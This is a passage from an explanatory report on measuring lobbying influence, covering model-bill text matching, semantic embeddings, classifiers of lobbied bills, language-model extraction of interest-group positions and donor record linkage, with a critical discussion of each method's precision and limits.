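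Three Conservative MEPs received most of the attention in Britain. Open Rights Group's *Data Protection Regulation*, a briefing from a digital rights organisation, gives the share of each member's amendments that contained lobby text as 25.45% for Malcolm Harbour, 23.64% for Sajjad Karim and 22.73% for Giles Chichester. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Crowdsourced lobby exposé shows Internet giants have footprints on our data privacy*, by a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, attributes 14 copied amendments to Harbour and 10 to Chichester, out of dozens from 19 MEPs. Together, the two sources imply totals of 55 amendments for Harbour and 44 for Chichester. With numbers this small, one copied amendment more or less would move Harbour's share by almost two percentage points, so the decimals mean very little.

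Harbour, replying for himself and his colleagues, said he had consulted widely, including with consumer representatives and small businesses, and had proposed the amendments he thought would most improve the law (Hastings, 2013, *Lobbyists' demands were 'copied into law by MEPs'*). Rivals said MEPs on the privacy side had also copied from sympathetic groups. Eva Lichtenberger, a Green MEP, answered that the two sides were not comparable, because industry had sent hundreds of submissions and non-profit groups far fewer. LobbyPlag's founder, Marco Maas, said he had asked a German MEP where the wording of one amendment came from, and the MEP did not know.

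Open Rights Group itself warned that the percentages were partial, since nobody had traced the remaining amendments, and that MEPs often use outside text because they lack expertise of their own. Its examples also show how hard it is to decide what to count:

- Harbour's amendment on consent was word for word what Amazon and eBay wanted. Members of two other committees proposed it as well, so one piece of lobby text produced three amendments.
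- Harbour and a colleague copied a definition from the American Chamber of Commerce, then added a clause that Open Rights Group thought weakened privacy even further. The lobby wrote most of the words, but not the part that the campaigners disliked most.
- The European Banking Federation wanted to delete a provision that let consumer groups file complaints, and an MEP proposed deleting it. Any opponent of the provision would have written the same amendment, with or without a lobbyist.

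### Bills on artificial intelligence

More recent counts cover AI bills, which both companies and civil rights groups have been drafting for legislators. Workday sells software, some of it AI-based, that employers use to hire and manage staff. In March 2024, The Record's *How software giant Workday is driving state legislation to regulate AI* described a confidential model bill from the company and found very similar language in bills from California, Connecticut, Illinois, New York, Rhode Island and Washington.

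One borrowed line limits the rules to software designed to be "the controlling factor in making a consequential decision". Critics told The Record that employers could escape the law by saying a person made the final decision. Workday said the law should distinguish decisions controlled by AI from those an informed human makes with AI's help.

The Record had evidence besides matching text. James Maroney, the Connecticut senator behind one of the bills, said he had considered Workday's ideas after its executives sent him the model. A Washington representative said he had worked with Workday and other technology companies. In California, the sponsor's press release quoted a Workday lobbyist who was pleased to have contributed.

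A year later, Pham and colleagues counted bills that shared at least ten sentences with a model bill from Workday, the Lawyers' Committee or ALEC.

| Model bill | 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to mid-April | Total | Where |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers' Committee | 4 | 3 | 5 | 12 | Congress 5, Illinois 2, Massachusetts 2, New York 2, Washington 1 |
| Workday | 3 | 5 | 1 | 9 | Illinois 3, California 2, New York 1, Oklahoma 1, Rhode Island 1, Washington 1 |
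| ALEC | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | Indiana 1, North Carolina 1, Texas 1, Utah 1 |

That makes at most 25 bills, or 1.4% of the 1,804 in the collection. The ACLU, which helped produce the study, had endorsed one of the bills in the first row, the federal AI Civil Rights Act. The same counting rule applied to all three models, but the Lawyers' Committee model is longer than the other two, so a bill could reach ten shared sentences by copying a smaller proportion of it. The difference between 12 and 9 is therefore not good evidence that the Lawyers' Committee had more success than Workday.

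The study largely confirmed The Record's list, with two differences. Connecticut's SB 2 fell below the threshold, and the software found a similar bill, Oklahoma's HB 3835, that The Record had not listed.

The Connecticut result is awkward because the bill is Maroney's, and he had said where some of the ideas came from. The Record may still have been right. A reporter can decide that one borrowed sentence matters because it determines which employers the law covers, while a ten-sentence threshold counts it the same as any other sentence. The bill may also have changed, since Maroney was still revising it when The Record published its story, and Pham and colleagues analysed only the latest version of each bill. The Oklahoma result shows the advantage of software, which can check every bill on a topic, including those no source has mentioned to a reporter.

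Neither method shows how the text reached each state. Workday told The Record that it had not lobbied on AI governance in Illinois or Rhode Island, but four of the nine bills that resemble its model come from those two states. Legislators may have passed the language to one another. Maroney ran a working group for legislators from several states, and the Washington representative had discussed his bill with a colleague in California.

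The dates raise a similar problem for the model bill that the Lawyers' Committee released in December 2023. Four of the bills that resemble it date from that year. Legislators may have added the matching text in later versions, or the Committee may have borrowed it from existing bills.

### Who checked the matches?

To measure precision, somebody has to read a sample of the flagged bills and decide how many contain text from a model bill. Reading 200 of the newspapers' 10,000 bills, chosen at random, would be enough to estimate precision to within about seven percentage points. Recall is much harder to measure, because the reader has to find copied bills that the software missed. If 1% of bills are copies, a random sample of 200 would contain about two.

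The newspapers' published explanation of their method gives neither figure, and Joe Walsh, who reviewed the scoring, did not report an error rate. The strict threshold makes it likely that most of the 10,000 bills contain a lot of model text, but it also means that the software missed many others. If the newspapers' estimate of 10,000 weaker matches is right, they counted about half of the bills that copied from the models on their list. The count also leaves out bills that copied from models the newspapers didn't have.

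The abstract of *The Legislative Influence Detector* also reports its totals without giving precision or recall. The project's suggested cutoff of 100 is a rule of thumb and does not show how many of the 14,137 matches with model bills are correct.

Linder and colleagues describe in much more detail how they tested alignment against policy tables from the National Conference of State Legislatures. The organisation made the tables for its own purposes, not to identify copying. The researchers randomly sampled 100 pages from its website and kept the 34 tables that were recent enough and listed fewer than 100 bills. These tables listed 1,573 bills, 1,000 of which were in the researchers' database. About 6% of the resulting pairs of bills came from the same table.

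Pairs with alignment scores above 100 almost always came from the same table, so precision was very high, but recall was close to zero because most same-table pairs scored lower. Linder and colleagues point out that even a search with very low recall can return many interesting pairs from a collection this big. The method is therefore a poor way to estimate how many such pairs there are, though it is good at finding examples.

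The total also depends heavily on the score threshold. The software aligned about 225 million pairs, of which 1.3 million scored above 100 and 43,000 above 1,000. Raising the threshold from 100 to 1,000 removes about 97% of the matches.

The test has a more basic limitation, because bills can share a table without any copying. Two bills that share a copied paragraph would also count as a false pair if the organisation had put them in different tables. The test contained no model bills, so its precision does not apply directly to claims that a particular group wrote a bill.

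Linder and colleagues ran two further checks on the method. States that had often adopted each other's policies also shared more text, with total scores about 46% higher. Among the highest-scoring pairs of bills, scores also tended to be higher when the sponsors had similar political views. Both results suggest that the software detects real patterns in how policies spread, but they provide little evidence about any single match.

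Burgess and colleagues used software to judge LobbyBack's results, counting a sentence from a model bill as reused if its word-count similarity to a sentence in a state bill was above 0.85, a cutoff that had worked in an earlier study. They also checked whether LobbyBack had put the right bills in each cluster by comparing the cluster with the bills returned by a search for the model bill. But they had used the same search procedure to build the clusters, so a copied bill that the search missed would be absent from both lists and would not count as an error.

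The LobbyBack paper acknowledges that precision is hard to measure. An extra bill in a cluster might be a mistake, or it might be a real copy that the search had failed to connect to the model, and someone would have to read it to find out. It is similarly unclear why the search found no matching cluster for 1,486 model bills, about 80% of those collected. Perhaps legislators ignored most of those models, or perhaps they changed the text too much for the search to recognise it. LobbyBack also produced 4,446 clusters from the full collection of state bills, but these are only groups of similar bills, and someone would have to investigate each one to find out whether it came from a model bill.

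### Whose model bills are on the list?

Suppose the Landlords' League and a Tenants' Union have each written 100 model bills, and legislators have copied every one of them three times. A researcher who has collected 80 of the League's models and 20 of the Union's will find 240 copies of landlord bills and 60 of tenant bills. The League's bills will appear to account for 80% of the copying, even though legislators copied both groups' bills equally often.

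Early collections could be criticized as one-sided. InformationWeek's *Data for Good* complained that the Legislative Influence Detector's 2,400 model bills came largely from ALEC Exposed, a project set up to expose ALEC. Its parent organization, the Center for Media and Democracy, is regarded by many people as left-wing. The article argued that a transparency tool should treat both sides alike, but did not say that the matches were wrong. Data Science for Social Good planned to search the web automatically for other groups' model bills. Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin studied only ALEC, which suited their question about business power but provides no comparison with other groups. LobbyPlag had the same weakness because it relied on leaks from MEPs who were worried about corporate lobbying.

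Later lists are broader. The newspapers included models from liberal and conservative groups, and Burgess and colleagues searched the web for phrases such as "model law". Their 1,846 models include 708 from ALEC, 470 from the non-partisan Council of State Governments, 269 from the State Innovation Exchange and 399 from smaller groups. This range answers the charge that the researchers looked at only one side, but the list may not be representative, because nobody knows how many models each side has written. It has more than twice as many models from ALEC as from its liberal counterpart, the State Innovation Exchange, which could reflect how much each group writes or how much each one publishes.

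A count based on public documents will include more copies from groups that publish their models, and may include none from a company that emails its draft to a sponsor. An ALEC spokeswoman told Wyloge and colleagues that the group's model policies are on its website, where anyone can compare them with a bill. Workday's draft, by contrast, was confidential until somebody gave it to a reporter.

Even with a good list, someone has to decide how to categorize each model bill. The newspapers labelled models by the mission or ideology of the group that wrote them. Some conservative groups also promote bills that help particular industries, and the newspapers gave those models whichever label seemed dominant. Moving them from "conservative" to "industry" would change both totals, even though the matches would stay the same.

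One way to avoid the problem is to compare state bills with each other instead of with model bills. When Linder and colleagues did this, 0.66% of pairs of Republican bills from different states scored above 100, compared with 0.43% of Democratic pairs. The shares did not clearly differ at scores above 1,000, but the Republican share was again higher above 5,000. So the greater conservative copying found in some counts may be partly real. But legislators in the same party can share text without any outside group, so the comparison does not show how much of the shared text came from lobbyists.

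Lists of model bills also go out of date. The Communications Workers of America union published model legislation on AI in the workplace after Pham and colleagues had finished collecting bills (CWA, 2026). Anyone who repeated their study with the original three model bills would miss bills based on the union's text, and could conclude that unions had little part in writing AI laws.

### Copied text and changed outcomes

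Even a perfect count would show only where text had been copied, not which laws would have been different without the copying. The headline on Hastings's article said that MEPs had copied lobbyists' demands "into law", but they had only proposed amendments, which committees and then the whole Parliament still had to vote on.

Counting only enacted bills helps, but it can miss changes made before a bill passes. One of the Arizona bills that matched legislation elsewhere set rules for when pharmacists could substitute cheaper versions of biological drugs, which are made from living organisms. The original text required a call to the prescribing doctor for every substitution. Pharmacists and health insurers opposed the bill until legislators softened provisions like this one, and it then became law. The bill would count as a success for whoever wrote the original text, even though its opponents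 had won important changes.

Legislators may also choose a text because they already support the policy. Andrew Sherwood, an Arizona senator who helped with a bill to ban ivory sales, told Wyloge and colleagues that he looks at other states' legislation when he starts on his own. He thought Congress would find a proposal more convincing if ten states had already passed it. The copied text is then part of the legislator's strategy, and perhaps no lobbyist changed anyone's mind.

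Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin also estimated that laws derived from ALEC's proposals lowered states' top income tax rates and increased income inequality. Even if this is correct, it doesn't show that ALEC caused those effects, because a legislature that wanted lower taxes might have passed a similar law without ALEC's draft.

Counts also miss lobbying that leaves no text to match. A group that persuades a committee chair not to schedule a bill may have got everything it wanted without being counted. Other groups change a bill by persuading legislators to see a problem differently. *From Debate to Statute* (Bosley, Esterling and Park, 2026) compared a nuclear waste bill before and after a 2017 congressional hearing, and used a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to judge which changes reflected what witnesses had said. The testimony seemed to affect technical provisions mainly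 by framing the problem, and less often by supplying the wording. This was a trial on a single bill, and the researchers say the AI's judgements still need systematic checking.

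## Can software detect influence when no text was copied?

Suppose Representative Marsh has never read the Landlords' League's model bill. In its position paper, the League complains that landlords can't defend themselves against old mould claims because the evidence has disappeared. Marsh tells the chamber that nobody can fairly answer for a damp wall that a tenant painted over three years ago. The argument is the same, but the two texts share almost no words, so a text-matching tool would find nothing.

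Researchers have tried to detect influence without copied text by comparing the meaning of texts, training software to recognise the kinds of bill that attract lobbyists, and extracting groups' positions from lobbying reports. These methods find patterns, but it is much harder to tell whether the patterns are influence, because nobody has a list of proven cases to test the software on.

### Comparing speeches and position papers by meaning

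Suresh and colleagues looked for MEPs and lobbies that wanted the same things during the 2014–2019 parliamentary term. They used the lobbies' position papers, 51,432 speeches and 104,996 amendments. Many position papers run to more than 1,000 words, but the comparison software could process only 256 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time. The researchers therefore translated the speeches into English with other software, then used the 2023 version of ChatGPT to condense each paper and speech into three or four sentences.

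Amendments needed a different approach because a one-word change is hard to compare with a position paper. The researchers gave the chatbot the old wording, the new wording and the title of the law, and asked it to write a sentence that a lobby supporting the change might put in a position paper. It correctly interpreted a change from "shall" to "should" as turning a requirement into a recommendation. But when an amendment added or deleted a whole article, it tended to invent an explanation, so the researchers kept only the 88,853 amendments that modified existing articles.

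A second model turned each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, even if their words differ. The embeddings in this study had 384 numbers each, but two are enough to show how the comparison works:

| Text | Embedding |
|---|---|
| Marsh's speech on mould claims | (0.8, 0.6) |
| The League's position paper | (0.6, 0.8) |
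| A position paper on fishing quotas | (0.6, −0.8) |

To get the cosine similarity of two embeddings of this kind, the software multiplies the first numbers together, does the same for the second numbers, and adds the results. For Marsh and the League, that is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96. For Marsh and the fishing paper, it is 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0. (This shortcut works because all three embeddings have a length of 1.)

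The score for an MEP and a lobby is the highest similarity between any text by the MEP and any paper by the lobby. The method uses the highest similarity rather than the average because a lobby may care about only one law, and averaging would hide a close match on it. But this tends to give higher scores to MEPs and lobbies that produce more text. An MEP with 100 speeches and a lobby with 50 papers have 5,000 chances of a high score, while an MEP with five speeches and a lobby with two papers have ten.

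Two texts can also score as highly similar when they disagree about the same thing. In one speech, an MEP called for the rapid introduction of Privacy Shield, an arrangement for sending Europeans' personal data to the United States. In a position paper, a lobby group urged the European Commission not to adopt it, arguing that it did not protect the data well enough. Summaries of the two texts had a similarity of 0.904. A speech and a paper that both supported tax advantages for a new European pension product scored 0.916, so the scores barely distinguish agreement from disagreement.

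Suresh and colleagues added an entailment check to remove such pairs. A model trained on pairs of sentences estimates the probability that one text supports the other, contradicts it, or does neither. For most pairs of a speech and a paper, "neither" was the most probable answer, so the researchers ignored that probability and kept a pair if support was more probable than contradiction. This removed the Privacy Shield pair and kept the pension pair.

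The test of the method was whether pairs with high scores had retweeted each other or held a meeting. The table gives the AUC for several versions of the method and for some simple methods that ignore the texts' content.

| Method | AUC for retweets | AUC for meetings |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| MEP and lobby come from the same country | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| Number of speeches × number of position papers | 0.65 | 0.67 |
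| Number of amendments × number of position papers | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Meaning of speeches | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Meaning of speeches, with the entailment check | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Meaning of amendments | 0.70 | 0.77 |

Comparing meanings works better than every simple method, but the advantage for meetings is modest. Counting amendments and papers, without reading any of them, achieves an AUC of 0.72. The difference is clearer at the strict thresholds a newsroom would use. The comparison of amendments found 21% of the pairs that had met, while counting alone found 15%, averaged over thresholds that flag at most 5% of the other pairs. The entailment check hardly changes the AUC, but it makes the matched texts more useful to a reader.

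Retweets and meetings are only proxies for influence. A retweet usually shows agreement with a single post. Retweets are also so rare that most pairs the software flags at the researchers' chosen threshold have none.

The meetings also took place after the speeches and amendments, so they can't have influenced them. Certain MEPs didn't have to publish their meetings until 2019, so the researchers used meetings from the following term, to which 125 of the MEPs had been re-elected.

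A pair with no match may also have agreed in a document that the software never processed. The filter that picked out position papers found only 39% of those in a hand-checked sample, and the study left out individual companies, which rarely publish such papers.

When the researchers grouped the links by party, social and environmental lobbies matched left-leaning groups more often, while agriculture, technology and pharmaceutical lobbies matched the right. This is reassuring about the software, since random errors wouldn't produce such a sensible pattern. But anyone who knew the parties' programmes would have expected the same pattern even without any lobbying.

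### Predicting which bills attract lobbyists

Slobozhan, Ormosi and Sharma (2020), in *Which bills are lobbied?*, tried to identify lobbied bills without using lobbyists' documents. Companies often lobby for similar favours, such as subsidies, patents or protection from competitors. The researchers reasoned that if this lobbying succeeds, the bills companies lobby on should come to resemble one another, and software could learn to recognise them.

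One study used records from OpenSecrets, a non-profit that tracks money in American politics, to compare about 54,000 federal bills with reported lobbying to about 48,000 bills with none recorded. One of the best models was a logistic regression, which gives every word or two-word phrase a positive or negative weight, adds up the weights of those in a bill, and converts the total into a probability. It did about as well as the neural networks tested, and people can read its weights.

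The model had an AUC of 0.86 and classified 78% of bills correctly. When the researchers counted a bill as lobbied only if it had at least ten recorded instances of lobbying, the AUC rose to 0.93, and with a minimum of 50 instances it was 0.95. They took the increase as a sign that heavier lobbying changes a bill's text more.

Another explanation is that some kinds of bill attract lobbyists and others don't. Hardly anyone pays a lobbyist to work on a resolution honouring a basketball team. The paper's own table of subjects shows how uneven lobbying is:

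| Subject | No recorded lobbying | Recorded lobbying | Share with lobbying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commemorations | 3,934 | 414 | 10% |
| Congress | 3,928 | 849 | 18% |
| International affairs | 4,107 | 2,008 | 33% |
| Taxation | 3,485 | 5,679 | 62% |
| Health | 3,364 | 6,943 | 67% |
| Finance | 723 | 2,086 | 74% |

The full table has 34 subjects, enough to calculate how well a bill's subject alone predicts lobbying. Guessing "lobbied" for every bill in subjects where most bills had lobbying, and "not lobbied" for the rest, would be right 63% of the time. Ranking bills by the share of bills in their subject that had lobbying would give an AUC of 0.67. So broad subject explains a good part of the result, but far from all of it.

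The rest could still reflect finer differences in topic. "Health" includes a bill on drug patents and a bill on an awareness week, and the model can tell them apart by their vocabulary. Its most important terms include "copyright", "patent", "cancer screening" and "flood insurance". Slobozhan and colleagues suggest that words such as "patent" may indicate protection for particular companies. But a bill on patents has to use the word, whether a drug company or a critic of drug companies wrote it. Another important term, "congress appropriation", comes from bills that divide up federal money, which interest anyone who hopes to receive some.

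The list also includes legislators' surnames. In a later version of the work, *Detecting shadow lobbying*, Slobozhan, Ormosi and Sharma tested a model that used only the names of each bill's sponsors and cosponsors. It had an AUC of 0.80. Length is another clue. Bills with no recorded lobbying averaged 1,063 words, those with 1 to 49 instances averaged 1,992, and those with 50 or more averaged 5,739. Lobbyists may have added some of those words, but long bills also affect more people and give more groups a reason to lobby.

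Even a perfect score on this test would not show influence, because the label only indicates whether somebody lobbied on the bill. If a landlords' group fights a tenants' bill and changes nothing in it, the bill still counts as lobbied. A better test would follow a bill through successive drafts and compare provisions that a group had asked for with similar ones that no group had mentioned, which would keep the topic and sponsor the same.

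### Looking for lobbying that nobody reported

*Detecting shadow lobbying* uses the same idea to search for bills on which people may have lobbied illegally without disclosing it. When a bill has no recorded lobbying, it is hard to tell whether nobody lobbied on it or somebody did and hid it. To train the model, Slobozhan and colleagues treated a random sample of 14,103 such bills as not lobbied and compared them with 14,103 that had at least 50 recorded instances of lobbying. The model then estimated the probability that each remaining bill had been lobbied on. They repeated this five times with different samples and averaged the results.

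The model had an AUC of 0.94 on a random selection of bills when given all its inputs. The AUC fell to 0.81 when the researchers trained the model on earlier bills and tested it on later ones. They suggest this is because the ways lobbying changes bills vary over time. A model that relied on topic would also lose accuracy as Congress took up new subjects. The AUC for such a tool on this year's bills would probably be closer to 0.81.

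The model gave about 10% of recent bills without recorded lobbying a probability above 90%. The paper presents these probabilities as the chance that a disclosure offence took place, and lists the 20 legislators whose bills had the highest average probabilities. That interpretation goes far beyond the evidence, because a high probability means only that a bill resembles bills that attract a lot of lobbying. Even a proven offence would not be the sponsor's, because the duty to report belongs to lobbyists and their employers.

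The percentages are also misleading. The training data contained equal numbers of the two kinds of bill, so the model started from even odds. Nobody knows what share of the bills without recorded lobbying had in fact been lobbied on, but if it were only 5%, a score of 90% would correspond to a real probability of about 32%, assuming the model was otherwise accurate.

The 2020 paper included an earlier version of this search and listed the 25 bills with the highest probabilities. Four of them date from the Congress that first met in January 2019, the same month the researchers say they accessed the lobbying records. Lobbyists' first quarterly reports on those bills were not due until April. Slobozhan and colleagues acknowledged the possible delay and argued that later reports would prove the model right. If so, the model can usefully predict which bills people lobby on, but the lobbying it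 predicted was disclosed rather than hidden.

A company may also have an innocent reason for not filing a lobbying report. *Corporate Stances on Societal Issues in the US* (2026) found that 185 of the 836 companies it studied had filed none between 2008 and 2025, and inferred that their spending had stayed within the legal thresholds for registering. That inference assumes that companies obey the law, but people looking for shadow lobbying suspect that some don't. To determine whether a particular company lobbied without reporting it, an investigator would need evidence beyond these records, such as emails, calendars or a witness.

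### Extracting positions from lobbying reports

The federal lobbying report has no field for whether a group was for or against a bill, but some lobbyists include this where they describe their work. One report contains the phrase "defeat S. 23 and H.R. 1249", and another includes "our support" for a Medicare bill. In *Measuring Interest Group Positions on Legislation*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) used software to collect such statements from reports filed between 2009 and 2022.

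The researchers split the descriptions into lines and found about 1.4 million pairs of a line and a bill number. They kept the lines that contained one of 25 keywords, such as "endorse", "defeat", "amend" or "watch". GPT-4, a language model from 2023, then sorted each line into one of five categories: support, oppose, amend, monitor, or only mention the bill. This produced 82,421 positions.

In the much larger number of cases where the report didn't make the position clear, they used a graph neural network. This is software that makes predictions from connections, here between interest groups, bills, legislators and lobbyists. The graph links each group to the bills it lobbied on, each legislator to the bills they sponsored, and each lobbyist to any member of Congress they used to work for. Suppose the Landlords' League and a Property Managers' Guild hire the same lobbyists and usually take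 the same side. If the League opposes a bill and the Guild's report gives only the bill's number, the network will probably predict that the Guild opposes it too.

Together, the two stages produced 279,104 positions on 42,475 bills:

| Source of the position | Support | Oppose | Amend or monitor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The report's wording | 25,099 | 5,706 | 51,616 | 82,421 |
| The network's prediction | 54,204 | 5,456 | 137,023 | 196,683 |
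| Both stages | 79,303 | 11,162 | 188,639 | 279,104 |

The two stages are not equally reliable, and the network supplied 70% of the positions. The researchers report 97% accuracy for GPT-4, measured on 391 lines from the reports that two of them had labelled independently and agreed on. Leaving out disagreements gives a clean set of answers, but it also removes the hardest lines. If the test had included another 100 lines that the two disagreed on, and GPT-4 had got half of those right, its accuracy would have been 87%. The paper doesn't report the number of disagreements.

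A second check used MapLight, a non-profit whose staff recorded groups' positions from websites, press releases and government records. In 1,182 cases where both sources recorded a group's support for or opposition to the same bill, they agreed 91% of the time. This is good evidence that GPT-4 can read a plainly worded report. Some of the disagreements may not be errors, since a group can say one thing to the public and another to Congress, or change its mind.

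The network did less well, choosing the right category in 78.5% of test cases. Its F1 score (out of 100) was 79 for support but only 64 for opposition. Most of the answers used to grade the network came from GPT-4 or MapLight, so any mistakes in them carried over into the test. Kim and colleagues kept only the predictions that the network gave a probability above 90%, which should have removed many errors, but they do not report how accurate the remaining predictions were.

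The test cases may also have been easier than the cases the network was meant for. Every test case involved a group that had stated its position somewhere, but the network was meant to infer the positions of groups that had not. Its predictions also rely on the assumption that groups behave like their associates, so it is likely to be wrong about a company that quietly breaks with its trade association. Such a company would interest a reporter more than one that follows its association.

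The dataset is less useful for finding out who fought a bill than its size suggests, because two thirds of the positions are "amend or monitor" and only 4% are opposition. The researchers merged amending with monitoring because the network was bad at telling them apart, although a group that wants to gut a bill has little in common with one that is only watching it. Even the clear labels depend on the lobbyist's choice of words. One report described telling members of Congress that the country needed more visas for skilled workers, but its correct label was "monitor" because it then listed the immigration bills the lobbyist had "watched".

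The paper also reports that support rises as bills approach enactment, while opposition and requests for changes rise before a veto. The second finding is based on three vetoed bills. Even a larger sample would not show which causes which, because groups may rush to support a bill once they expect it to pass.

Comparisons with older datasets show that the choice of source matters. Kim and colleagues could match only 13% of MapLight's 194,479 positions to a lobbying report. They concluded that most of the groups in MapLight don't lobby directly, though some matches probably failed because the same group had different names in the two sources. They also used their data to place groups on a scale from conservative to liberal, and compared this with scores from DIME, which infers groups' ideology from their campaign donations. For 218 groups in both, the correlation was 0.19 (0 means no relationship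 and 1 a perfect one), so a group's donations are a poor guide to the side it takes on bills.

### Counting keywords

The simplest way to analyse lobbying reports is to search them for keywords. In February 2026, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen published *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), a count of lobbyists whose reports mentioned artificial intelligence, data centres, autonomous vehicles or a few related terms. It found 3,570 in 2025, or 26% of all federal lobbyists, up from 1,332 in 2022. Corporations and their trade groups accounted for 82% of the activity when each lobbyist is counted once for every client.

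Anyone can repeat this count, and it needs no training data. It answers a limited question well, because a rise this steep is unlikely to come from changes in wording alone. But it doesn't show what the lobbyists wanted or how much time they spent on AI. A lobbyist who raised AI once in a year counts the same as one who worked on nothing else.

Tanglis and O'Grady warn that searching for phrases misses some lobbying. A report that mentions only "energy infrastructure" may be about data centres, but adding that phrase to the search would also return many reports about pipelines and power lines.

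A search can also return irrelevant material. In *Feeling the Elephant*, the blogger cainhillier tried to sort reports on AI by issue and found that "safety" could mean protecting children online or preventing AI systems from pursuing the wrong goals. Searching for "preemption", the word for federal law overriding state law, mostly turned up reports about banks. One filing showed that Microsoft had paid a lobbying firm $60,000 for work on AI, cloud computing, supply chains, privacy, government surveillance and several other subjects.

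A language model could sort out most of the ambiguous words by reading the sentences around them, which a keyword search can't do. No software can work out how much of the $60,000 was spent on AI, because the form has no field for that amount.

### What newer language models can and can't fix

The systems from Suresh and colleagues and from Kim and colleagues used language models from 2023. Models have improved a lot since then, and repeating the studies today would probably reduce some of the weaknesses described above. A current model could read a whole position paper instead of a summary and would rarely confuse support for Privacy Shield with opposition to it.

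Before the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issues a rule, it publishes a proposal and invites written comments. Researchers can therefore compare the proposed and final texts and read the dated requests made in between, which is better material than most legislatures provide. In *Who Gets Heeded?*, Fan and Yao (2026) analysed 70,075 comments on 36 proposed EPA rules. They used GPT-5 to help divide the rules into single obligations, such as a deadline or a reporting duty. A language model then decided which obligations each comment addressed. On 100 test pairs, its agreement with human readers was 0.82, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

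The software was poor at measuring how the obligations changed. For this step, Fan and Yao used embeddings and cosine similarity, treating a similarity between 0.85 and 0.95 as an editorial change and one between 0.55 and 0.85 as a change of substance. They then read 150 pairs themselves and asked whether a company would have to behave differently under the final version. The software's agreement with the human answers on whether a change was editorial or substantive was only 0.14. It had put 58 of the obligations in their main comparison in the editorial group, but after the human check only 15 belonged there.

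Methods that measure influence by similarity of meaning can miss small changes to numbers, deadlines and exemptions, which are often what lobbyists want. If a lobbyist persuades Marsh to replace "within 90 days" with "within 30 days", the embedding hardly changes, but a tenant loses two months.

The main results also fall far short of proving influence. The EPA revised 69% of the obligations that five or more commenters had addressed, compared with 52% of the others. Within the same rule, however, the difference could not be distinguished from chance. Most revisions were to obligations that nobody had commented on. The agency also revised obligations about as often when commenters supported them (68%) as when they opposed them (62%). Perhaps controversial rules attract more comments and also change more for other reasons, such as lawsuits or the agency's own reconsideration.

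Other recent work focuses on what groups say they want. In *Traceable by Design*, Bertaglia, Gui and colleagues (2026) built a language-model system and dashboard for analysing submissions to EU consultations. But Batzdorfer and Santagiustina (2026) argue in *Reproducibility is not construct validity* that a submission may be a poor guide to a group's views. They used 348 submissions to the European Commission's consultation on regulating AI, all from respondents who had also answered survey questions. A language model scored each submission for concern about safety, concern about rights, and the importance it placed on explaining AI decisions.

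The model's scores agreed almost perfectly across five runs, at above 0.99, but their correlation with the same organisations' survey answers was only 0.03 for safety, 0.10 for explanations and 0.18 for rights. Business associations in particular sounded more worried in their submissions than in the survey. The two measures differ slightly, since the model searched the text for expressions of concern and the survey asked organisations how strong their concern was. Researchers sometimes offer consistency as evidence that a tool works, but here consistent scores were only weakly related to the groups' own answers.

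### The missing list of known cases

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to report how accurately a current language model identifies known cases of influence. Researchers have instead tested whether software reads a report correctly, matches a comment to the right obligation, or agrees with a survey. A tool must pass these tests to be useful, but it could pass all of them and still do no better than guessing at which lobbyists changed a law.

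A proper test would require investigating individual cases. Researchers would need cases in which documents or witnesses show that a group got a provision changed, cases in which the legislator had already decided to make the change a group asked for, and cases in which a group lobbied hard and got nothing. Leaked emails, interviews with former legislators, and drafting files from states that make them public could supply some examples. With a few hundred cases, researchers could measure precision and recall for influence instead of for retweets.

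Such a list would still over-represent groups that put their requests in writing. Investigators find it easier to prove that a lobbyist wrote a clause than that a conversation changed a legislator's mind, so software trained or tested on proven cases might do worst on the lobbying that leaves the fewest records. Some cases would remain uncertain even if every document were available, because legislators themselves may not know whether a lobby's argument changed their minds.

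## How are donations, gifts and personal holdings linked to what legislators do?

Suppose a Bob Smith gives $500 to Representative Marsh's campaign in 2023. In 2024, a Bob Smith who manages flats for a large landlord gives $2,000, and three months later Marsh introduces the bill on mould claims. Someone has to decide whether the two donations came from the same person before a reporter can say how much the landlord's manager has given Marsh. Donors have no standard identification number, so any tool that links money to votes depends on thousands of similar decisions.

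Statisticians have worked on this problem, called entity resolution, since the 1940s. *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (Binette and Steorts, 2020) describes an early project that matched birth records to marriage records. Reporters used an automated version on the Panama Papers, a large leak of offshore company files, according to the Global Investigative Journalism Network's *Beyond the Hype*.

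### One Bob Smith or two?

The strictest rule links two records only if every field agrees, so it misses matches when someone has moved, changed jobs or used a different form of their first name. Linking on the name alone can combine records from different people. Binette and Steorts report that more than two thirds of the authors in MEDLINE, a database of medical research, share a name with at least one other author. They also show two voter records from Durham, North Carolina, with the same full name, middle initial, age and sex but different addresses. Each record has its own voter number, but people who move sometimes get a second number, so the records could belong to one woman or two.

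Most record linkage software treats each field as a piece of evidence, using a model that Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter published in 1969. Splink's *The Fellegi-Sunter model*, a guide to free software from Britain's Ministry of Justice, explains the calculation. Each field has two probabilities:

- *m* is the chance that the field agrees if both records belong to the same person. It falls below 1 when people move or clerks make typing errors.
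- *u* is the chance that the field agrees if the records belong to different people. It is high for sex and very low for a street address.

The software multiplies the odds of a match by *m*/*u* if a field agrees and by (1 − *m*)/(1 − *u*) if it differs. The probabilities below for the two Bob Smiths are invented.

| Field | *m* | *u* | Multiply by, if it agrees | Multiply by, if it differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
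| Name | 0.9 | 0.001 | 900 | 0.1 |
| Address | 0.8 | 0.0001 | 8,000 | 0.2 |
| Employer | 0.7 | 0.01 | 70 | 0.3 |

The calculation also needs starting odds. If the 2023 file lists 10,000 donors and one of them is the manager, the odds that a random record is his are about 1 to 10,000.

| What the two records show | Odds of a match | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Same name, nothing else recorded | 900 ÷ 10,000 = 0.09 | 8% |
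| Same name, different address and employer | 900 × 0.2 × 0.3 ÷ 10,000 = 0.0054 | 0.5% |
| Same name and employer, different address | 900 × 0.2 × 70 ÷ 10,000 = 1.26 | 56% |
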